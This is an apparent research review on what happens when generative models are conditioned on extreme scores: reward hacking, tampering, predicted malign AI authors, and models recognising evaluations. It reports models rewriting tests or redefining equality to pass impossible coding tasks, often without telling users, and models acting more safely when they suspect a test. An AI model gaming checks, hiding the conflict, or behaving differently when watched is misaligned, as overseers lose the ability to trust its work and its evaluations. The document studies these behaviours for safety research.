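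A language model's training data includes text about doping scandals, retracted papers and rigged elections, so the model can learn about fakery even if none of the game records in that data is fake. But it also has to apply what it has learned. If it treats "final score: 150" as a position on a scale, it will extrapolate a trend regardless of what it has learned about cheating. To behave as the calculation suggests, it would have to treat an honest result and a fake as competing explanations of this particular record and assign them roughly the right probabilities.

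### Fraud, faulty measurement and tampering

When a model infers that a requested score is false, its behavior depends on how the falsehood came about. If the person described altered the record after the game, or the scoreboard misread at random, the model just plays normally. In the equivalent case, a language model writes a convincing paper about a drug that doesn't work. The user gets a worthless answer, but the model hasn't interfered with anything.

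Measurement errors work differently when particular behaviour triggers them. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues identify three ways a learned reward can score bad text highly. Mistakes in the training labels can coincide with some pattern in the text, a pattern can accompany good text without making it good, or the new text can be unlike anything the reward was trained on. Conditioning on a high score favours all of these patterns, because the score did follow them in the records. In *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Charlie Steiner argues that conditioning on human ratings still exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme. He nevertheless prefers it to training a model to maximise ratings, as long as people regularly achieve the requested rating.

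The closest measurements come from a cruder way of conditioning on a high score, which is to generate many answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 examples and treated a separate model's scores as the true scores. As the number of answers grew, the true score rose and then fell in some cases, and fell from the start in others. The problem was worse with fewer training examples and when 25% of the labels were wrong.

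*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that is atypical of the model's output. This follows the same logic as the crossover, since an unusual answer with a very high score is more likely to have been scored wrongly. But an honest answer far better than all the others might also look atypical, and would then be penalized.

With tampering, the agent itself changes its score, so a model that infers tampering will tamper. Suppose recorded agents tamper 1% of the time, which always produces a recorded success and never a real one. Honest play succeeds 10% of the time, and the record shows this correctly. Conditioning on recorded success raises the share of tampering from 1% to 9.2% and lowers the rate of real success from 9.9% to 9.1%. Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* has an exact formula for such cases:

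$$\frac{\text{gain from conditioning on the record}}{\text{gain from conditioning on the truth}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}}{\mathcal I}}\;\cdot\;\text{correlation}.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the action-influence for real success, and $\tilde{\mathcal I}$ is the same quantity for recorded success. The correlation is between the actions' advantages on the two measures. In this example the square root is 8.2 and the correlation is −1, so conditioning on recorded success lowers real success by 8.2 times as much as conditioning on real success would raise it.

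If the standard is harder, so that honest play meets it only once in 1,000 attempts while tampering works as well as before, the share of tampering after conditioning rises to 91%. Russo shows that for a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, success conditioning gives a rare action only a small probability. But the limit depends on the data, and it becomes very loose when a rare action accounts for most of the successes. On the chi-squared measure, it rises from 0.67 under the easy standard to 82 under the hard one.

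Sam Marks argues the other side in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. A model trained on people who never tampered should rarely tamper, whatever score a user requests, because it learned to behave like them. Under Bayes' rule, an action that the behaviour policy never takes has probability zero given any condition the rule covers. Marks acknowledges that an unfamiliar input might still produce unfamiliar behaviour, and that tampering might not differ much from acceptable behaviour. A request for a score beyond the training data is such an input, and a general language model's training data certainly includes text about tampering.

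### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. No published experiment seems to have requested a score above the observed maximum and checked whether the model then began to hack. Marks proposed suitable tests, including one in which an agent waters tomatoes in a grid world where it can cheat, in a known way, by putting a bucket on its head. Another would check whether an agent discovers a bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* presents software for training language models with a reward score in the prompt, but no results from Marks's tests appear to have followed.

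Impossible coding tasks come closer to a request with no honest answer, because the program has to pass tests that contradict its instructions. Any pass is therefore evidence of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), models rewrote the tests, redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, counted function calls so that the answer could vary, and wrote special code for the exact cases tested.

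In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at such tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about written dilemmas. Three models cheated 264 times in total, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those episodes. When the models cheated, a message that all tests pass was true, just as the image of the diamond accurately shows the screen in front of the lens. But the models may have cheated because earlier training rewarded passing tests, without inferring anything about what would cause a pass. The tasks also didn't include a series of increasingly extreme requests.

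Other experiments show that hacking can depend on a condition stated in the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models on arithmetic puzzles with a checking program that they could overwrite. They exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt described it and almost never otherwise. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model entirely on solutions that cheated. When the training prompts told it to care only about passing the given tests, it cheated less after that instruction was removed. Unrelated instructions reduced cheating much less. Both results are consistent with a model tying its behaviour to whatever explanation the prompt provides, but neither experiment required the model to infer that explanation from an improbable score.

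A user could ask for output that a better judge would approve, instead of output with a higher score. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this with one-digit sums in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A model had to say whether a user's answer was right, and its prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which the model had never encountered. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

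This was a mild extrapolation, because rejecting wrong answers already scored higher with the less suggestible half of the training evaluators. In three of the nine training runs, the model also kept its habit of agreeing. In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers with labels naming the slant, then prompted it with "UNBIASED", a label absent from training. An automated grader judged 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels and 82.0% for the original model, which was not trained on the slanted answers.

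## The view that the likeliest author is another AI system

A result better than any person has achieved can also be genuine, because its author might not be a person. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model asked to continue an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, chess programs were so much stronger than people that a good enough game almost certainly came from a program. A good predictor should therefore continue it with a program's moves.

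In chess, predicting another AI's moves gives the user what they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues are worried about text that people will read and act on, such as a full solution to the alignment problem. If the most likely author of that text is an AI, the model predicts what that AI would write. The AI might be malign, meaning that its goals conflict with people's and it would deceive them to achieve those goals. The user would then be reading a prediction of a deceptive text, presented as the solution they asked for.

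They saw a harmless sign of this in GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland essay about jobs and society. They then prompted it with "This article was written by", and it continued with "an AI writer". They take this to mean that the model had by then classified its own text as AI-written. But its later training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and when they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, it answered "Sophia".

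### How skill and date change the odds

The weight of an AI author is the share of all texts that AIs write, multiplied by the fraction of those texts that are as good as the one requested. Hubinger and colleagues expected both numbers to rise as AIs wrote more of the internet and their writing improved.

Suppose that the quality of human proofs follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and that AI proofs have the same spread and a mean of $m$. If AIs write a share $a$ of all proofs, the odds that an AI wrote a proof of quality $x$ are

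$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(m-50)(2x-m-50)}{200}\right).$$

| Requested quality | AIs write 0.1% of proofs, mean 40 | AIs write 0.1%, mean 60 | AIs write 10%, mean 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12,000 to 1 for a human | 220 to 1 for a human | 2 to 1 for a human |
| 90 | 90,000 to 1 for a human | 30 to 1 for a human | 4 to 1 for an AI |
| 110 | 660,000 to 1 for a human | 4 to 1 for a human | 27 to 1 for an AI |
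| 130 | 4.9 million to 1 for a human | 2 to 1 for an AI | 200 to 1 for an AI |

As long as AIs write worse proofs than people, asking for a better proof makes a human author more likely. Once the AIs' average score reaches 60, each 10-point increase in the requested score multiplies the odds of an AI author by about 2.7.

A date in the prompt also matters, because it affects how many capable AIs the model predicts there are. Hubinger and colleagues think the future probably contains more powerful AIs than the present, so if a prompt is set in 2050, a less surprising result is enough to make a deceptive AI the best explanation. Setting the prompt in the present doesn't avoid the problem, because a full solution to alignment appearing today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might be a better explanation than human researchers.

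It's unclear whether models treat such dates as real. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. Their best guess was that models of the time mostly treated a future date as made up by a present-day author.

### Why a weak imitation is still untrustworthy

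Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict malign superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, before anyone has built one. A model only has to give some probability to such an AI existing and having written the text, so the training data needn't contain anything by one.

A model far less capable than a superintelligence could only guess at what one would write. They compare such a model to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. They think hundreds of such researchers could pose a real threat to humanity's survival.

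The danger is that a user who believes an honest expert wrote a safety plan may miss a deliberate flaw that any competent person could have planted. But a weak model can't plant a flaw it doesn't understand, and its deceptions should be easier to catch. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the output, but it doesn't show that an imitation would be as dangerous as the AI it imitates.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that asking a model to predict the future is safe if that future is unlikely to contain misaligned AIs, and unsafe if it probably contains them. Without a remedy, the method therefore works only when things were going to turn out well anyway.

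### The 2022 debate on simulating researchers

The argument developed in a series of forum posts in 2022, several of them written under Hubinger's guidance. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) imagines a prompt that introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher. If Alice then answers questions well, she might be a helpful expert, an overconfident human who got lucky, or a deceptive AI that is playing along until it can take over. Adding 132 correct proofs to the prompt makes the overconfident human less likely but does nothing to rule out the deceptive AI, which could also have written them.

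Jermyn proposed exposing a deceptive Alice by describing a world in which a malign AI would gain by revealing itself, such as one where a desperate country offers its weapons to any superhuman AI that helps destroy an enemy. He acknowledged that an AI could commit in advance to acting only in ways too subtle for people to notice.

His most ambitious prompt describes a world that banned research on more capable machine learning in 2000 and spent 2% of its economic output on alignment. Its researchers finish a textbook in the year 4000, others take a century to check it, and the model has to supply the contents. One commenter thought such an unlikely history would suggest that a deceptive AI had secretly taken over and staged events so that people in our world would simulate it and copy its work. The commenter based this on a theoretical argument about predictors that favour whatever has the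 shortest description. Someone replied that a language model's assumptions come from its training data, and asked why a staged history should be more likely than one in which people just behaved oddly.

The disagreement is about how much probability a model assigns to a hidden AI before it reads the prompt, and no general argument about prediction can settle that. Another commenter doubted that a model would work through 2,000 years of history at all. If the story only primes the model, this commenter saw no reason to think that using it would be safer than asking for the textbook directly.

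*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, by the forum member Jozdien, proposes simulating a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher. Jozdien reasons that the training data already contain the information needed to describe such a person, and that a predictor would be safer than a system built to pursue a goal. Jozdien also acknowledges that the simulated researcher might be deceptive, behaving well until it saw something hard to fake in a simulation, such as the factors of a particular very large number, and then acting on its real aims.

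Commenters questioned both the method and the danger. One pointed out that a prompt such as "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher" controls only the text, and asked whether small changes in wording would produce very different advice. They also warned that a superhuman researcher is so far from the training data that the output might not resemble human thought at all. Jozdien replied that larger models seemed less sensitive to wording. Another commenter thought it would be strange for a good predictor to describe people who notice flaws in their simulated world, because it could predict a world without the flaws. Jozdien agreed, but thought a very unlikely world could still make its inhabitants suspicious.

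*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) raises the same worry about a method that doesn't mention superhuman ability. A quantilizer picks at random from the best outputs of some trusted source, for example the best 10%. The paper warns that if the source is a language model imitating good and capable people, stricter selection will at first find better biologists, or the same biologist on the best day of their life, but may eventually find a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Choosing from the best 1% makes any kind of output at most 100 times more common, so the risk stays small if deceptive AIs were rare enough to begin with.

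One commenter on that post suggested always asking for a fairly good biologist and adding the model's outputs to its training data, so that the standard for "fairly good" slowly rises. The reply was that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to AI-like behaviour, but that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI.

### The price of an unlikely condition

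*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al., 2022) quantifies how conditioning on an unlikely outcome raises the probability that a manipulative AI is behind it. Suppose a condition has probability $x$ of arising naturally, but a manipulative AI would ensure that it arose. Seeing the condition met then multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by $1/x$. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a one-in-ten condition raises the probability of manipulation to 9%, and a one-in-1,000 condition raises it to 91%.

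They nevertheless call the present risk "currently very low" and recommend using some of it up. They compare carrying out a plan with asking a model to describe a world in which the plan worked. If the model gives probability $n$ to a world without a manipulative AI, and the plan would work naturally with probability $c$, the described success is natural with probability

$$\frac{nc}{nc+1-n}.$$

With $n=0.99$ and $c=0.1$, this is 91%, compared with a 10% chance that the plan works in reality. Simulation is the better choice when $c<2-1/n$, which requires $n$ to be above one half. The comparison treats a failed plan and a manipulative text as equally disastrous. For someone who could safely try again after a failure, even a 9% risk of manipulation might be too high.

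The assumption that the AI always meets the condition matters a lot. A commenter pointed out that the AI would have to guess what people would ask for, and suggested choosing the condition at random. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive useful events, each with a natural probability of one in eight. Asking for a particular one multiplies the odds of manipulation by eight if the AI knows which it will be. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses right a quarter of the time, and the odds only double. But a reply showed that asking for any of the four, without specifying which, would also double the odds, because their combined natural probability is one half. In this example, randomising is no better than making a less specific request.

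Lucassen and colleagues also based their low estimate of the risk in 2022 partly on the fact that nobody was yet running such simulations. We can infer little from that about what a model would predict if somebody did.

### Remedies and the limit at human ability

The most direct remedy is to describe a world in which AI authors are rare. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. Such events would make it less likely that anyone builds a powerful AI later. But they can't rule out an AI that already exists, and an AI able to fake any evidence could fake the disaster too. In the example with odds of 1 to 99, adding a 1-in-20 disaster to a 1-in-10 result raises the probability of manipulation from 9% to 67%, assuming the disaster doesn't make the result more likely.

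Training only on older text would lower the starting odds, because that text describes fewer powerful AIs, but it would also discard a lot of useful data. Another option is to train on everything and ask the model about an altered past. However, its training data would contradict that past, so it might treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence that someone had tampered with.

Another approach is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Any AI-written text that slips through is evidence against that rule. Even perfect filtering might not be enough, because a malign AI could persuade people to write text for it.

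A user could also accept an AI author and try to make it trustworthy, for example by describing a world where every major laboratory used a safe method of building AI. The user would need a good idea of what a safe method would be. If the model assigns no probability to the described method working, reports of its success will only raise the probability it assigns to mistakes or manipulation.

Splitting a hard problem into many modest requests keeps each condition fairly likely, but only if the requests are separate. Feeding one answer into the next prompt makes the new prompt less likely, because a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Even with separate requests, if each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of producing a deceptive AI's text, a user who makes many of them can expect about one such text in every 1,000 answers.

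The author may not matter for some tasks, such as writing formal proofs, because a computer can check the result. But Hubinger and colleagues note that almost nothing else people want from a powerful AI can be checked this way, and that the checking program could have flaws.

Their last proposal is to ask for less advanced work. They hope that careful conditioning can safely reach what any conceivable person or group of people could do, which is well above what an average person would write. They consider anything beyond the reach of every conceivable human society essentially impossible to get safely by conditioning, because asking for it guarantees an AI author. They also advise against requesting more than the model can produce, since this adds risk without improving the answer. The limit is hard to locate because it depends on the model's own estimate of what the best possible group of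 researchers could achieve, and nobody knows exactly what that is.

### When AI authors are ordinary

An AI is a much more plausible author of an impressive text now than it was in 2022. AI-written text is common on the internet and therefore in training data collected from it. Some record results also come from AI systems, such as the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. A model trained on news of those manuscripts could reasonably predict that an AI wrote a new proof that no mathematician could find.

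A malign author is less likely when a capable AI with no hidden aims could also have written the text. Suppose a hidden malign AI writes one text in a million and can produce any result a user requests, while a human text achieves a particular result once in ten million. If those are the only authors, a text that achieves the result has a 91% probability of coming from a malign AI. Now suppose ordinary AIs write 10% of all texts and achieve the result once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of an AI author rises to 99.9%, but the probability of a malign one falls to about 1%.

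The example assumes that no ordinary AI is malign. If 5% of them were deceptive, the probability of a malign author would be about 6%, however common AI authors became. The original problem would also return if a request were beyond the ability of ordinary AIs. If they achieved the result once in a billion attempts instead of once in 1,000, the malign AI would again be the most likely author, at about 92%. Progress in AI therefore shifts the danger to more extreme requests but does not remove it.

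At the same time, it weakens the advice to ask for less. When AIs write 10% of proofs and their proofs are better on average than people's, AIs write a third of the proofs at quality 70, a level many people reach. Asking for human-level proofs no longer guarantees a human author, although most of these AI authors may be harmless.

A model could also assign the highest probability to itself as the author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would make almost any output a correct prediction, since whatever the model writes is what it would have written. They expect developers to solve this problem anyway, because a model that continues its own text in this way isn't useful. They are more worried about a model that attributes its own output to an AI and then predicts what AIs in general would write.

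### How text about AI shapes the AI author

How malign a model predicts an AI author will be depends partly on the text about AI in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this text by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on similar text with most discussion of AI removed, which required replacing about 9% of the documents. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% AI-written documents. In one version's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's, they resisted the temptation to do so.

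The models then took the role of an AI assistant in situations with one acceptable choice and one harmful choice, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Most of the questions came from articles and interviews, and the added documents covered similar situations. The rest came from textbooks, which the added documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
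|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on textbook questions is good evidence that text about AI changes how a model expects an AI to behave, because the model hadn't read documents about those situations. The evidence for an effect in the other direction is weaker. Guessing between two choices would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may reflect uncertainty as much as malice, and the extra documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

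The effect also persisted after the training that turns a model into an assistant. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about good AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. But the version trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made such behaviour easier to correct later.

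These models were answering as "an AI assistant", which isn't the same as predicting the unknown author of an extraordinary text. A request for superhuman work may make a model draw on worse examples of AI behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a researcher's concern that training data portray superhuman AIs far more negatively than present ones. If so, a model could expect an ordinary AI to be helpful but a superhuman one to be malign, and a request for more capable work would shift its prediction from the first to the second. Tice and colleagues didn't vary how capable the AI in the prompt was, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

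Text that doesn't mention AI can also shape the AI author a model predicts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled, including in actions that never appeared in the stories. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of the people who use AI changed how much models trusted and cooperated with others. The predicted AI author may therefore be a mixture of fictional villains, real chatbots and people in similar roles, and cleaning up the text about AI would change only part of that mixture.

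The growing share of AI writing in training data can change which author a model expects only if the model can recognise AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) claims in its title that leading models can do this from a single text, and asks them to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on German chat messages, news articles and textbook summaries, and found that they held information that separated AI texts from human ones, but that their direct answers didn't reflect it. Several models' answers leaned the wrong way, and features that marked AI texts in one collection could mark human texts in another. A model might still use the information it holds to predict the next word, even if it doesn't use it when asked directly.

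## Whether language models reason from an improbable condition to its cause

The worries about faked results and AI authors depend on a language model treating an improbable prompt as evidence. The model would have to detect that the described result is unlikely, infer what could have produced it, and write accordingly. Several experiments each test one of these steps, but none seems to test all three with a request for a result more extreme than any in the training data.

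Suppose a language model has read game records with scores up to 100, and a user raises the score in the prompt from 100 to 150 and then to 500. The competing views predict different results:

- If the training data leave the answer undetermined, the play should depend on details that have nothing to do with the game. These include the network's design, the random numbers it started from, and whether the prompt says "150" or "one hundred and fifty". In the robot experiments, merging two tokens into one was enough to turn a level curve into a collapse.
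- If the model extends a trend, the play should keep improving until it reaches the limits of the game or the network. The experimenter has to judge this from the moves, ignoring the score written in the record.
- If the model infers a cause, the output should show signs of that cause. Luck would show up as reckless gambles, fraud as ordinary play or invented evidence under an impressive score, and an AI author as a computer's style of play.

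A single result rarely shows whether a model reasoned from an improbable condition to its cause. If a model conditioned on a score of 500 plays as it ordinarily does, it may have inferred that the scoreboard was broken or simply ignored the number.

### Chess models and stated ratings

Chess is a good test of these predictions because players have numerical ratings and chess programs can evaluate their moves. No published experiment seems to have conditioned a chess model on a rating higher than any in its training games, but several have varied the rating within the training range.

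*ChessGPT* (2023) describes a general language model trained further on chess games and commentary. The developers put a rating in the prompt and scored the model's moves on a scale where random moves get about 50%. The model scored 59.4% for ratings of 700–1000 and 59.8% for ratings of 2700–3000, a difference well within the margin of error. The developers suggest that it had learned one average way of playing for all ratings. A model that plays the same at 700 and 3000 has probably not learned to use the rating, so it is unlikely to infer anything sensible from a rating of 3500.

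Models with a dedicated input for the rating do respond to it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie learns one list of numbers for a very weak player, $e_{\text{weak}}$, and another for a very strong one, $e_{\text{strong}}$. It represents a rating $k$ as a blend of the two:

$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

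The formula also accepts ratings above 3000. For 3500, $\gamma$ is −0.2, so the input is 1.2 times the strong list minus 0.2 times the weak one. Maia-2, another model of human play, sorts ratings into 11 categories, the highest being "at least 2000", so a request for 3500 gives it the same input as a request for 2000. The two models would treat the same request differently because of how their designers encoded the rating, as the undetermined view predicts.

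Allie also fell short of high ratings within its range. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136 when conditioned to match them. When it was given a rating of 2500 and always chose its most probable move, it performed at 2260. It reached 2528 only with a search procedure that looked ahead at possible continuations. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and the network apparently couldn't reproduce those results on its own. Disappointing play at an extreme rating may therefore reflect a lack of ability, without the model inferring anything about luck or cheating.

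A low stated rating can also keep a model from using knowledge it has. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

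So a request above the top rating might bring out ability that ordinary requests leave unused. The experiment can't show whether it would, because the retraining used only moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting. Jiao and colleagues also note that language models playing novices may keep reasoning like experts. Asking a model for less skill than it has is a different problem from asking for more, since the model can already perform above the requested level.

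There is better evidence that chess models infer a hidden cause from ordinary games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a network trained to predict the text of chess games. A probe of the network's internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 much better than the same probe on an untrained network. The network had evidently learned to estimate skill from the moves, which helps it predict the next one. It was inferring a cause from its effects, but it had a long series of moves as evidence, and its training data included players at those skill levels. A model given an extreme rating at the top of a game record has only that number as evidence, and its training data includes no player with such a rating.

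### Dates and fabricated news

A language model that infers the state of the world from a prompt should change all related predictions together. If it infers that the year is 2050, for example, it should write about 2040 in the past tense.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this in two ways. They asked models directly for the current year, and they also had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If "was" is likelier than "is" or "will", the model is treating that year as past. Across 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the year at which the tense switched was within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average. Models can therefore separate past from future quite well without being asked to.

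When a model was told that it was a different year, its direct answer about the year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which its writing switched tense changed in only 1.7%. A model can thus say that it is 2050 and still write about 2040 as the future. This counts against the idea that a model infers one consistent world from a prompt and then describes it. It is only indirect evidence about extreme outcomes, because the prompt stated the year outright and the model didn't have to explain anything unlikely.

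Hubinger and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in GPT-3.5's judgments of newspaper excerpts. Although it often rejected future dates, it accepted an article about midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July. It also tended to use "today" to mean the real present when told to write from a future date. If the model was inferring how these texts came about, it missed fairly obvious clues.

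A language model that flags a text as false may still rely on it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave language models invented news articles about events after the models' training data ended, then asked them to forecast share prices and the answers to betting-market questions. When asked whether articles were fabricated, the models flagged the invented ones but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Yet the invented articles reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts they contradicted. Genuine articles in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often.

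Forecasts are a better test than continuations because a convincing continuation of a fraudulent paper doesn't show whether the model inferred the fraud. A forecaster that rates a report as probably invented should give it less weight, but these models' forecasts mostly followed the reports. The models may have treated the articles as material they were supposed to use, and they also flagged genuine news as suspect, so they were poor at judging authenticity. Even so, the result shows that a model's answer about a text's origin doesn't reliably predict how it will use the text.

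### Recognising a test

There is much more evidence about whether models infer from an implausible prompt that they are being tested. Safety researchers often put models in invented situations to see whether they misbehave, and a model that recognises that the situation is invented may behave better than it otherwise would.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), adding a threat of replacement to the scenario generally made an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious, though it did not express outright disbelief. We would expect this from a model that infers causes, since a dramatic story is more likely to be a test than a dull one. But threats of replacement also appear in well-known published tests, so the model may instead have recognised a familiar plot.

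Models mention the possibility of a test in a minority of cases. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks with simulated robots and looked for signs of suspicion in their written reasoning. It found them 19% of the time when models responded once and 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. The models rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images didn't look like photographs.

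In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), on the other hand, most of the models tested considered in a majority of runs whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Every environment was simulated, but all the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

Written reasoning may also leave out information that the model holds. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six models to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no suggestion that the question might be a test, and the probe's output hardly predicted which answers did contain one. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed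 a model's internal state toward "test", its answers mentioned tests more often.

Test questions and ordinary chat messages also differ in format, so a probe could tell a school mathematics problem from a casual request even if the network had not inferred why either was sent. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network reasons from a prompt to its cause.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The difference could also arise if the most obvious tests contained the most obvious hazards. In another episode, a model noted in its reasoning that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but then poured the liquid as instructed.

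These experiments come closest to the inference in dispute, because the models sometimes explain a strange prompt by how it came to be written. But the prompts described strange situations, and none described a result beyond the training data. Recent text also often discusses tests of AI systems, so it is easy for a model to explain a strange prompt as a test. A model might do this and still fail to attribute a score of 150 to a faulty counter.

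### Gibberish prompts

Sam Marks gives a different reason to expect models to behave normally on unfamiliar inputs. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, he points out that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced normal-looking pictures when prompted with gibberish, and that GPT-3, an early language model, tried to continue nonsense with normal-looking text. He calls this weak evidence that such models will behave predictably and safely in new situations, even if they don't behave competently.

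The evidence from gibberish inputs is weak partly because all three views can explain it. A network might ignore gibberish because its design happens to give the input little influence. Gibberish also has no position on a scale, so a model that extrapolates would have no trend to extend. And random letters carry almost no information about the picture, so a model that infers causes would fall back on typical pictures. The request for an unprecedented proof is different because its words are familiar and their meaning strongly suggests something unusual.

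Looking normal is also a low standard for safety, because a robot can cause harm by making a normal movement at the wrong moment.

Marks adds that GPT-3 responded more appropriately to nonsense questions after seeing some examples. So despite its first responses, it could treat a question as nonsense, but it needed a prompt that made this the expected response.

### What post-training changes

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. An extreme request has a different meaning once developers have turned the base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on ratings of the model's own answers.

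A base model treats a page that begins "The best proof ever written" as part of a document and predicts what such a document contains. An assistant is more likely to read "write the best proof ever" as an instruction. People send instructions like this every day, so there is no improbable event to explain. The assistant is the proof's author, and the superlative mainly indicates that the user wants a serious effort. If the assistant infers anything, it may be about the user, who could be exaggerating, joking or running a test.

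A better answer to such an instruction is therefore poor evidence that the model has extended a trend, because the assistant may have been performing below its ability before. Signs of cheating would be just as hard to interpret, as they were in the impossible coding tasks.

Some post-training can itself be described as conditioning. In an appendix, Marks considers reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing a text $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, ideal training leads to

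$$\pi'(x)\;\propto\;\pi(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the probability of the outcome. If $\beta$ is 1 and one text scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4. The assistant has in effect been conditioned on approval before the user types anything, and a request for the best proof ever adds a second condition. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many fine-tuned models still work as predictors, but they are less sure of this for models trained on human ratings.

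Post-training also seems to make models more explicit about their situation. Heidari and colleagues followed Olmo3-32B through training and found that the share of answers with any sign of suspecting a test rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. The probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base model, though less well. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the base versions of two models gave different answers for the current year depending on how the question was worded. After the first stage of post-training, they gave the same year every time.

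An assistant's comments about a prompt may therefore reflect habits from post-training, and they are weak evidence of what the base model would have predicted. Hubinger and colleagues ran most of their demonstrations on post-trained models because the base model tended to repeat itself or recite memorised text when it always chose the most probable word.

### An experiment with interchangeable causes

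The clearest test of the three predictions would change what a model has read about the causes of high scores while keeping the game records the same. The records could come from 10,000 honest plays of an invented game, with scores spread as in the earlier calculation about fakes (mean 50, standard deviation 10, best score about 89). Each record would give the score first and then the moves, which a program could replay to calculate the true score. Perfect play would earn 130 points, so a trend could continue beyond the best recorded score.

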